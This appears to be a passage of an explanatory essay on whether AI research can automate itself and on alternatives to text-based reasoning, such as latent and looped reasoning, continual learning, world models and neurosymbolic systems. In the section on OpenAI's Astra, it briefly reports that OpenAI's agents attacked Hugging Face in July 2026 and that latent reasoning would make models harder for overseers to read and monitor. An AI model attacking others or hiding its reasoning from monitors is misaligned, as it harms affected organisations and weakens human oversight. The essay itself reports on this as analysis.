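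By other estimates, the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model ability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the fourfold increase required. They stress that the data are poor and that the effect has recently been growing. Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger.

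Both estimates were published in September, before METR's findings. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, chips or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, although it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and isn't confident. Its findings make the larger shortfall harder to believe, but they don't show that progress would keep accelerating if the supply of chips and staff stopped growing.

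Expert opinion doesn't settle this either. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) mentions a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. They said only that it is possible, so they may still think it unlikely.

### Frozen weights and the need for data

In autumn 2025, three researchers told Patel in separate interviews that language models lack something basic in how they learn. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that the models imitate what people have written and don't learn from the results of their own actions while in use. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the models can't retain what a user tells them the way an employee would, and put human-level AI about ten years away. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, said that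 the models generalise far worse than people.

Frozen weights have hindered discovery less than this might suggest. The Navier–Stokes agents carried results forward as text, and developers can train the next model on new results. But frozen weights do slow learning, and until then a model has to rely on notes for anything it discovers.

The need for data is a more serious problem for research whose results can't be checked automatically. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. A child hears up to about 100 million words by the age of 13, so the model received more than 100,000 times as much language. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, still says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models' lack of basic learning abilities makes them less productive.

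Reinforcement learning also takes many attempts. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during its training, and software could grade each one almost instantly. If a model needed as many attempts to learn research judgement, and each had the $3,000 budget that Kirgis and colleagues allowed, the attempts could cost about $16 billion. Experts would also have to grade 5.3 million papers. Better training methods might need far fewer attempts, but a doctoral student can learn a good deal about choosing research questions from a handful of projects.

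## What other routes to very capable systems are proposed?

Researchers who doubt that written reasoning is enough have proposed both changes to language models and entirely different systems. Some want models to reason in internal numbers instead of words, or to keep learning after release. Others want systems based on models of the physical world, trial and error, or formal logic. Most of these systems would still use extra computation before answering or acting, so they would change where extended reasoning happens more than replace it.

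### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

One proposed route is latent reasoning, in which a language model passes its hidden state from one step to the next instead of writing each step as text. The hidden state is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents a token and is updated by each layer. To write text, the model has to reduce the last layer's hidden state to a single token, and only that token goes back to the first layer. Choosing one token out of 50,000 conveys at most about 16 bits. For this reason, Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes text as a bottleneck, which latent reasoning is an attempt to remove.

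*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut. A marker after the question switches the model into a latent mode, where its last hidden state becomes the next input directly, without a token being chosen. After a fixed number of these hidden states, which the paper calls "continuous thoughts", another marker switches the model back to writing text.

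Training starts with ordinary written solutions. Continuous thoughts then replace the first written step, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remain. The model learns only from how well it predicts the remaining text, so a thought doesn't have to mean the same as the step it replaced.

The researchers, most of them at Meta, tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One test was ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model has to find a path through a network of made-up categories. The table gives accuracy in percent.

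| Method | School word problems (GSM8K) | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Written steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the gradual training | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Gradual training with pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 96.6 |

On ProsQA, Coconut scored almost 20 points higher than written steps and used 14 tokens instead of 49. Hao and colleagues think this is because a continuous thought can represent several possible paths at once, while a written step commits the model to one. In one puzzle, when they made the model switch to text after one thought, the most probable next category had a probability of only 0.33. When it switched after two thoughts, a category on a different branch had a probability of 0.87.

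But pause tokens, which carry no result back to the first layer, did almost as well on ProsQA after the same gradual training, so most of the gain there came from the training rather than the continuous thoughts. On GSM8K, continuous thoughts scored ten points higher than pause tokens but about nine points lower than written steps. Coconut also needed the gradual training, which relies on written solutions. Without it, Coconut did no better than answering directly.

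Later methods still depend on text in this way. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI, in which a model learns to match its hidden states at certain steps to those of a teacher model that writes out its reasoning. *MUX* (2026) cites evidence that one family of latent methods often takes shortcuts to the answer. Another family does this less but is worse at keeping several possibilities open.

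Latent reasoning also makes it harder to sample many attempts. A continuous thought comes out the same every time unless someone adds noise, so voting and reinforcement learning have no varied attempts to choose from. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that latent thoughts suit parallel computation, while written steps remain better for tasks that need random sampling. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* says written reasoning may be a strong local optimum, so an alternative would need a lot of training before it became any better.

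### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth gives a model more serial steps for each token by running some of its layers several times. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model with 3.5 billion weights on about 800 billion tokens this way. Two layers turn the text into an internal representation e, a block of four layers runs r times, and two final layers predict the next token. Each run of the block computes

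s_i = R(e, s_(i−1))

Here R is the block and s_i is the hidden state after run i. The first state, s₀, is random, and the model receives e again on every run so that information about the question isn't lost. During training, r varied around an average of 32. With 32 runs, a model with eight actual layers has an effective depth of 132 layers.

The design was hard to train. In one failed attempt, the hidden states of all the tokens became nearly identical. In another, the model learned to ignore the result of the previous run, so repeating the block did nothing. The table compares the successful model with an ordinary one the team trained on the same kind of data. Scores are percentages.

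| Model | Training tokens | School word problems | Harder science questions (ARC) | Science facts (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one run | 180 billion | 1.8 | 27.0 | 73.2 |
| Recurrent, 32 runs | 180 billion | 9.0 | 29.2 | 80.6 |
| Recurrent, 32 runs | 800 billion | 34.8 | 38.2 | 93.5 |
| Recurrent, one run | 800 billion | 0.0 | 24.1 | 47.1 |

The last row makes recurrence look better than it is, because the model was trained to use about 32 runs, not one. The first two rows are a better comparison, but the recurrent model applied about 16 times as many layers to each token. The word-problem scores also come from prompts with written steps, so the extra runs supplemented a chain of thought rather than replacing it. Geiping and colleagues describe recurrence as a third way to improve models, alongside longer written reasoning and more weights.

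Computation is the main cost. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 small models with one, two, four or eight runs of a shared block, keeping the effective depth the same. They summarised a looped model's capacity as

effective size = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

where N_once is the number of weights the model uses once per token and N_rec the number it uses r times. If φ were 1, repeating a block would be as good as adding new ones, and if it were 0, repeating it would be useless. They measured 0.46, so doubling the number of runs doubles the block's cost but raises its contribution by a factor of only about 1.4. A model with 410 million weights and four runs performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as one with a billion.

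These results measure how well a model predicts text. In other comparisons that Schwethelm and colleagues cite, looped models did worse on prediction and factual knowledge with the same amount of computation, but matched or beat ordinary models on reasoning tests. Better designs may also reduce the disadvantage in prediction. Adding parallel connections between the runs raised φ to 0.65, while a common memory-saving training method, which Geiping and colleagues also used, lowered it to 0.38.

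Looped models have mostly stayed small. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) notes that several groups have released models with 1 to 3.5 billion weights. The machine-learning writer Raschka describes two of them. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, and Nanbeige4.2 runs 22 layers twice because its developers found that a third run added too little to justify the extra computation. Running the layers more times when answering doesn't reliably help either, according to *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026).

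Looping also creates a hardware problem for very large models. Developers split their layers across many chips that work like an assembly line, and looping sends work back to the start of the line while other chips wait. *Hidden Decoding at Scale* (2026), from Tencent's WeChat AI team, avoids this by turning each token into four parallel copies with different starting representations. This raised a 617-billion-weight model's score from 89.1% to 91.2% on GPQA Diamond and from 49% to 51% on FrontierMath. Each training batch took 4.4 times as much computation, and the comparison model did not get the extra computation to use in another way. Since the copies go through the layers together, they resemble filler tokens more than extra serial steps.

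### Does GPT-6 Astra reason in a loop?

OpenAI may already use recurrent depth in part of its leading model, GPT-6 Astra, according to a report by The Information described in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the model's reasoning readable. Raschka thinks the report is probably right but notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it.

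Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, looping could at most double GPT-4's depth of computation per token, while a 10,000-token chain of thought runs the network 10,000 times in sequence. Most of Astra's serial reasoning must therefore still pass through text. Raschka credits Astra's performance mainly to better training methods and data.

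Kahn also writes that studies found looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computation. That claim fits poorly with Schwethelm and colleagues' results. Looping reduces the memory needed to store weights, but each run of a layer takes about as much computation as a new layer would. It saves computation only if the model runs fewer layers in total, counting repeats, for example by stopping early on easy tokens.

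The strongest objection to latent reasoning is that people can't read it. Investigators relied partly on written chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Several safety researchers told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

### Learning after release

Continual learning would let a model's weights keep changing while it is in use. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. They taught a small neural network to add one to a number and then to add two. It quickly lost the first skill, because learning the second changed the weights that both depended on.

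Test-time training avoids forgetting by making the changes temporary. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), Akyürek, Damani and colleagues tried it on ARC puzzles, where the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. For each puzzle, they made extra examples by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids. They trained a small set of additional weights on these examples, had the model answer the puzzle, and then discarded those weights.

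With test-time training, a model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of the puzzles. Combined with a method that writes programs, it solved 61.9%, about as many as an average person. The next month, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a separate hidden set without updating its weights. Test-time training produced a large gain for a small model, but a much larger reasoning model did well without it.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tried to make such changes permanent in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. Their model wrote study notes on a passage, trained on them, and then answered questions without seeing the passage. Training on the passage alone gave 33.5% accuracy, and adding the model's notes gave 39.7%. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to write more useful notes, which raised accuracy to 47%, slightly higher than with notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

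The method was slow because grading one set of notes meant training the model on it, which took 30 to 45 seconds. It also didn't prevent forgetting, and the model's accuracy on earlier passages fell as it studied new ones. A model that changes after release also raises a safety problem, because it is no longer the model that the developer tested.

Google researchers have designed networks in which one part learns as it reads. In their Titans design, a small memory module changes its weights most when the text is surprising, so it stores what the model couldn't predict. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, has described his goal as a system that learns jobs by doing them, but his company has published almost nothing about its methods.

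### Predicting the world instead of words

A world model predicts how a situation will change, including what would follow from a particular action. Yann LeCun thinks that language models lack such a model and that predicting text will never give them one. He also objects to predicting video pixel by pixel, because a system watching a car approach a junction would have to guess the position of every leaf on the trees, which is impossible and useless.

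His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It converts what the system sees into a short abstract description and predicts the description of what it can't see. Training reduces the error

error = | P(E(x), z) − E′(y) |

Here x is the visible part of a video and y the hidden part. The networks E and E′ produce descriptions, the network P predicts one description from another, and z is extra information, such as which part is missing. The networks can omit the leaves from their descriptions because unpredictable details only increase the error.

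The networks could reduce the training error to zero by giving every video the same description, but the system would then have learned nothing. JEPA systems usually prevent this by training only E and P directly and setting the weights of E′ to a slow-moving average of E's weights.

The best-known demonstration is Meta's V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained on more than a million hours of internet video. They then added a predictor and trained it on less than 62 hours of robot video to learn how a robot arm's movements change the scene. The system receives a photograph of the goal and uses the predictor to test hundreds of possible movements. It makes the movement that should bring it closest to the goal, then observes the scene again and makes a new plan.

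The team tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that had not contributed any training data. It always moved the arm to the target position. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating people's demonstrations, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box.

These results are promising, but the tasks were short and simple. For picking and placing, people also supplied photographs of the intermediate stages, so the robot did not have to break down the task itself. It needed about 16 seconds to plan each movement, and its performance depended on the camera's position. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, says that planning with world models still works only on fairly short, specific tasks.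 LeCun's supporters hope that it will extend to abstract goals such as entering a new market, but they have yet to demonstrate this.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. The company plans to build general world models that predict the results of actions, and expects to start with fundamental research. Other companies' models still predict images. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, for example, generates scenes that a user can move through. Developers already use world models to help train self-driving cars.

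### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They say models have less and less to gain from human text, which also limits what they can discover. A system that had learned only from people three centuries ago might explain everything with Newton's physics. To find something better, it would have to make predictions, run experiments and see where it was wrong.

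One proposal is to build agents that act and learn over months or years, instead of in short, separate conversations. Their rewards would come from measurements of the world. For instance, an agent that helps a user get fit could learn from the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and the user's comments could change how much each measurement counts.

One way to learn from delayed results is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s and which neuroscientists later linked to dopamine in the brain. It updates an estimate of how well things will go:

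V(s) ← V(s) + α × (r + γ × V(s′) − V(s))

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the current situation, r is any immediate reward, and V(s′) is the value of the next situation. The learning rate α controls the size of the update, and γ controls how much future rewards count. Suppose a game program estimates its chance of winning at 50% and, after a move, at 70%. With α at 0.1 and γ at 1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52%. The program can therefore learn from each move without waiting for the end of the game.

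Dreamer, a system that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learned from scratch to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes a long series of steps such as making tools and finding iron. It learned a world model of the game and practised inside that model. Dreamer was the first system to collect a diamond without any human examples, but it received a reward for each of twelve milestones on the way, and the researchers made blocks easier to break.

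The usual objection to learning by trial and error is that it takes too much experience. A learner in Florida needs 50 supervised hours of driving for a licence, according to Transformer, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, the learner would drive 1,500 miles in that time, less than a hundred-thousandth of Waymo's total. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since Waymo's software could drive long before it reached 200 million miles and the learner already had years of experience of the physical world. But agents can't make millions of mistakes in a hospital or a company. A measured reward, such as a daily step count, can also be easy to cheat.

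Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, and press reports in 2026 put its first funding round at about $1 billion. Sutton works with Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's company. Periodic Labs, which raised $300 million in 2025, takes the less radical approach of connecting language models to laboratories where robots test the models' ideas, so that physical experiments provide the reward.

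### Combining neural networks with explicit rules

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with symbols and rules that a program can apply exactly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, has argued for them since the 1990s. In one of his early experiments, a simple network learned to copy binary numbers from examples that were all even, so the last digit was always 0. When he gave it an odd number, it still put 0 at the end. A person would see that the rule is to copy the input, and a program could store that rule using a variable that stands for any number.

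Rule-based systems also have weaknesses. In the 1970s, researchers questioned doctors about bacterial infections and turned their answers into hundreds of if-then rules. As Transformer points out, the resulting program lacked anything the doctors knew but could not put into words. Sutton argues in his well-known "bitter lesson" that general methods that use a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build in human knowledge.

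Hybrid systems combine a language model with other software and use each for what it does best. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024), a language model suggested points and lines to add to a geometry problem, and a rule-based program worked out what followed. It solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the best earlier program solved 10. Later that year, AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs in Lean, together scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into formal language, and one solution took three days.

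Both camps cite AlphaProof as evidence for their view. Marcus emphasizes that its neural network depends on a symbolic proof checker, Lean. Silver and Sutton credit its success to learning from experience, because it started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with Lean. Both descriptions are accurate, so we can't tell from its success which ingredient matters more. Language models have since reached gold-medal scores on olympiad problems by writing proofs in ordinary prose without a proof assistant, so olympiad mathematics does not require explicit symbolic rules.

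Marcus has also argued that reasoning models support his case when they improve by running code, because code is a symbolic tool. By that definition, most leading AI companies now build neurosymbolic systems. Harmonic's models, which are trained to write Lean proofs, are closer to what he originally proposed. His stronger claim is that models need symbols built into their design, not just symbolic tools they can call. That claim hasn't been tested at the scale of the largest language models.

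### Routes that need no AI

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also considers whole brain emulation, which would copy a human mind by scanning a brain in fine detail and simulating it on a computer. This could work without anyone understanding intelligence, but the technology is a long way off. In 2024, scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025, another group mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain with more than 500 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as how strong each connection is and how it changes with learning.

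Biological enhancement would make people more intelligent. Bostrom and Carl Shulman estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos by their genes could add about 11 IQ points if scientists knew enough about the genetics. Repeating this over five generations of embryos in a laboratory might raise IQ by as much as 65 points. In 2019, Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing one embryo from ten would add about 2.5 points with the genetic predictors of the time. Companies such as Herasight and Nucleus Genomics now sell embryo predictions and claim better accuracy. Repeated selection would require growing eggs and sperm from stem cells, which laboratories have done in mice but not in people. Any child born this way would also take about two decades to grow up, far longer than it takes to develop a new generation of AI models.

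### Do these routes replace extended reasoning?

The AI proposals differ in what they do with the extra computation between a question and an answer.

| Route | What happens to extended reasoning |
|---|---|
| Latent reasoning | Some of it moves from text into hidden states |
| Continual learning | It remains, and the model can store what it learns |
| World models | It becomes a search through imagined actions |
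| Learning from experience | It remains, but results shape it more than human examples do |
| Neurosymbolic systems | It remains, and a program carries out the exact steps |

Of the proposed routes, world models come closest to replacing the written chain of thought, but V-JEPA 2 still compares hundreds of possible movements before it makes one. Like a language model that samples many answers, it needs a way to judge its options, and it does this by how close each movement would bring it to the goal. LeCun accepts that a system should reason before acting but disagrees about what it should reason with.

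Supporters of language models reply that these models can incorporate the useful parts of every other approach. They have some evidence, since reasoning models already learn partly from their own attempts, agents run code and check proofs, and OpenAI reportedly uses recurrent depth in Astra. Sutton would object that a model that starts from human text and has its weights frozen after training has only part of what he proposes. World models could also be harder to incorporate if good predictions about the physical world require a different kind of training from the start.

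Language models may also become very capable before rival systems do. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working, and language models have far more money, data and users behind them than any rival. If they become good enough at research, they could help develop the missing methods. The best evidence against this would be a rival system that learns a new kind of work, outside games and robotics, from much less data than a language model needs, and no demonstration so far comes close.
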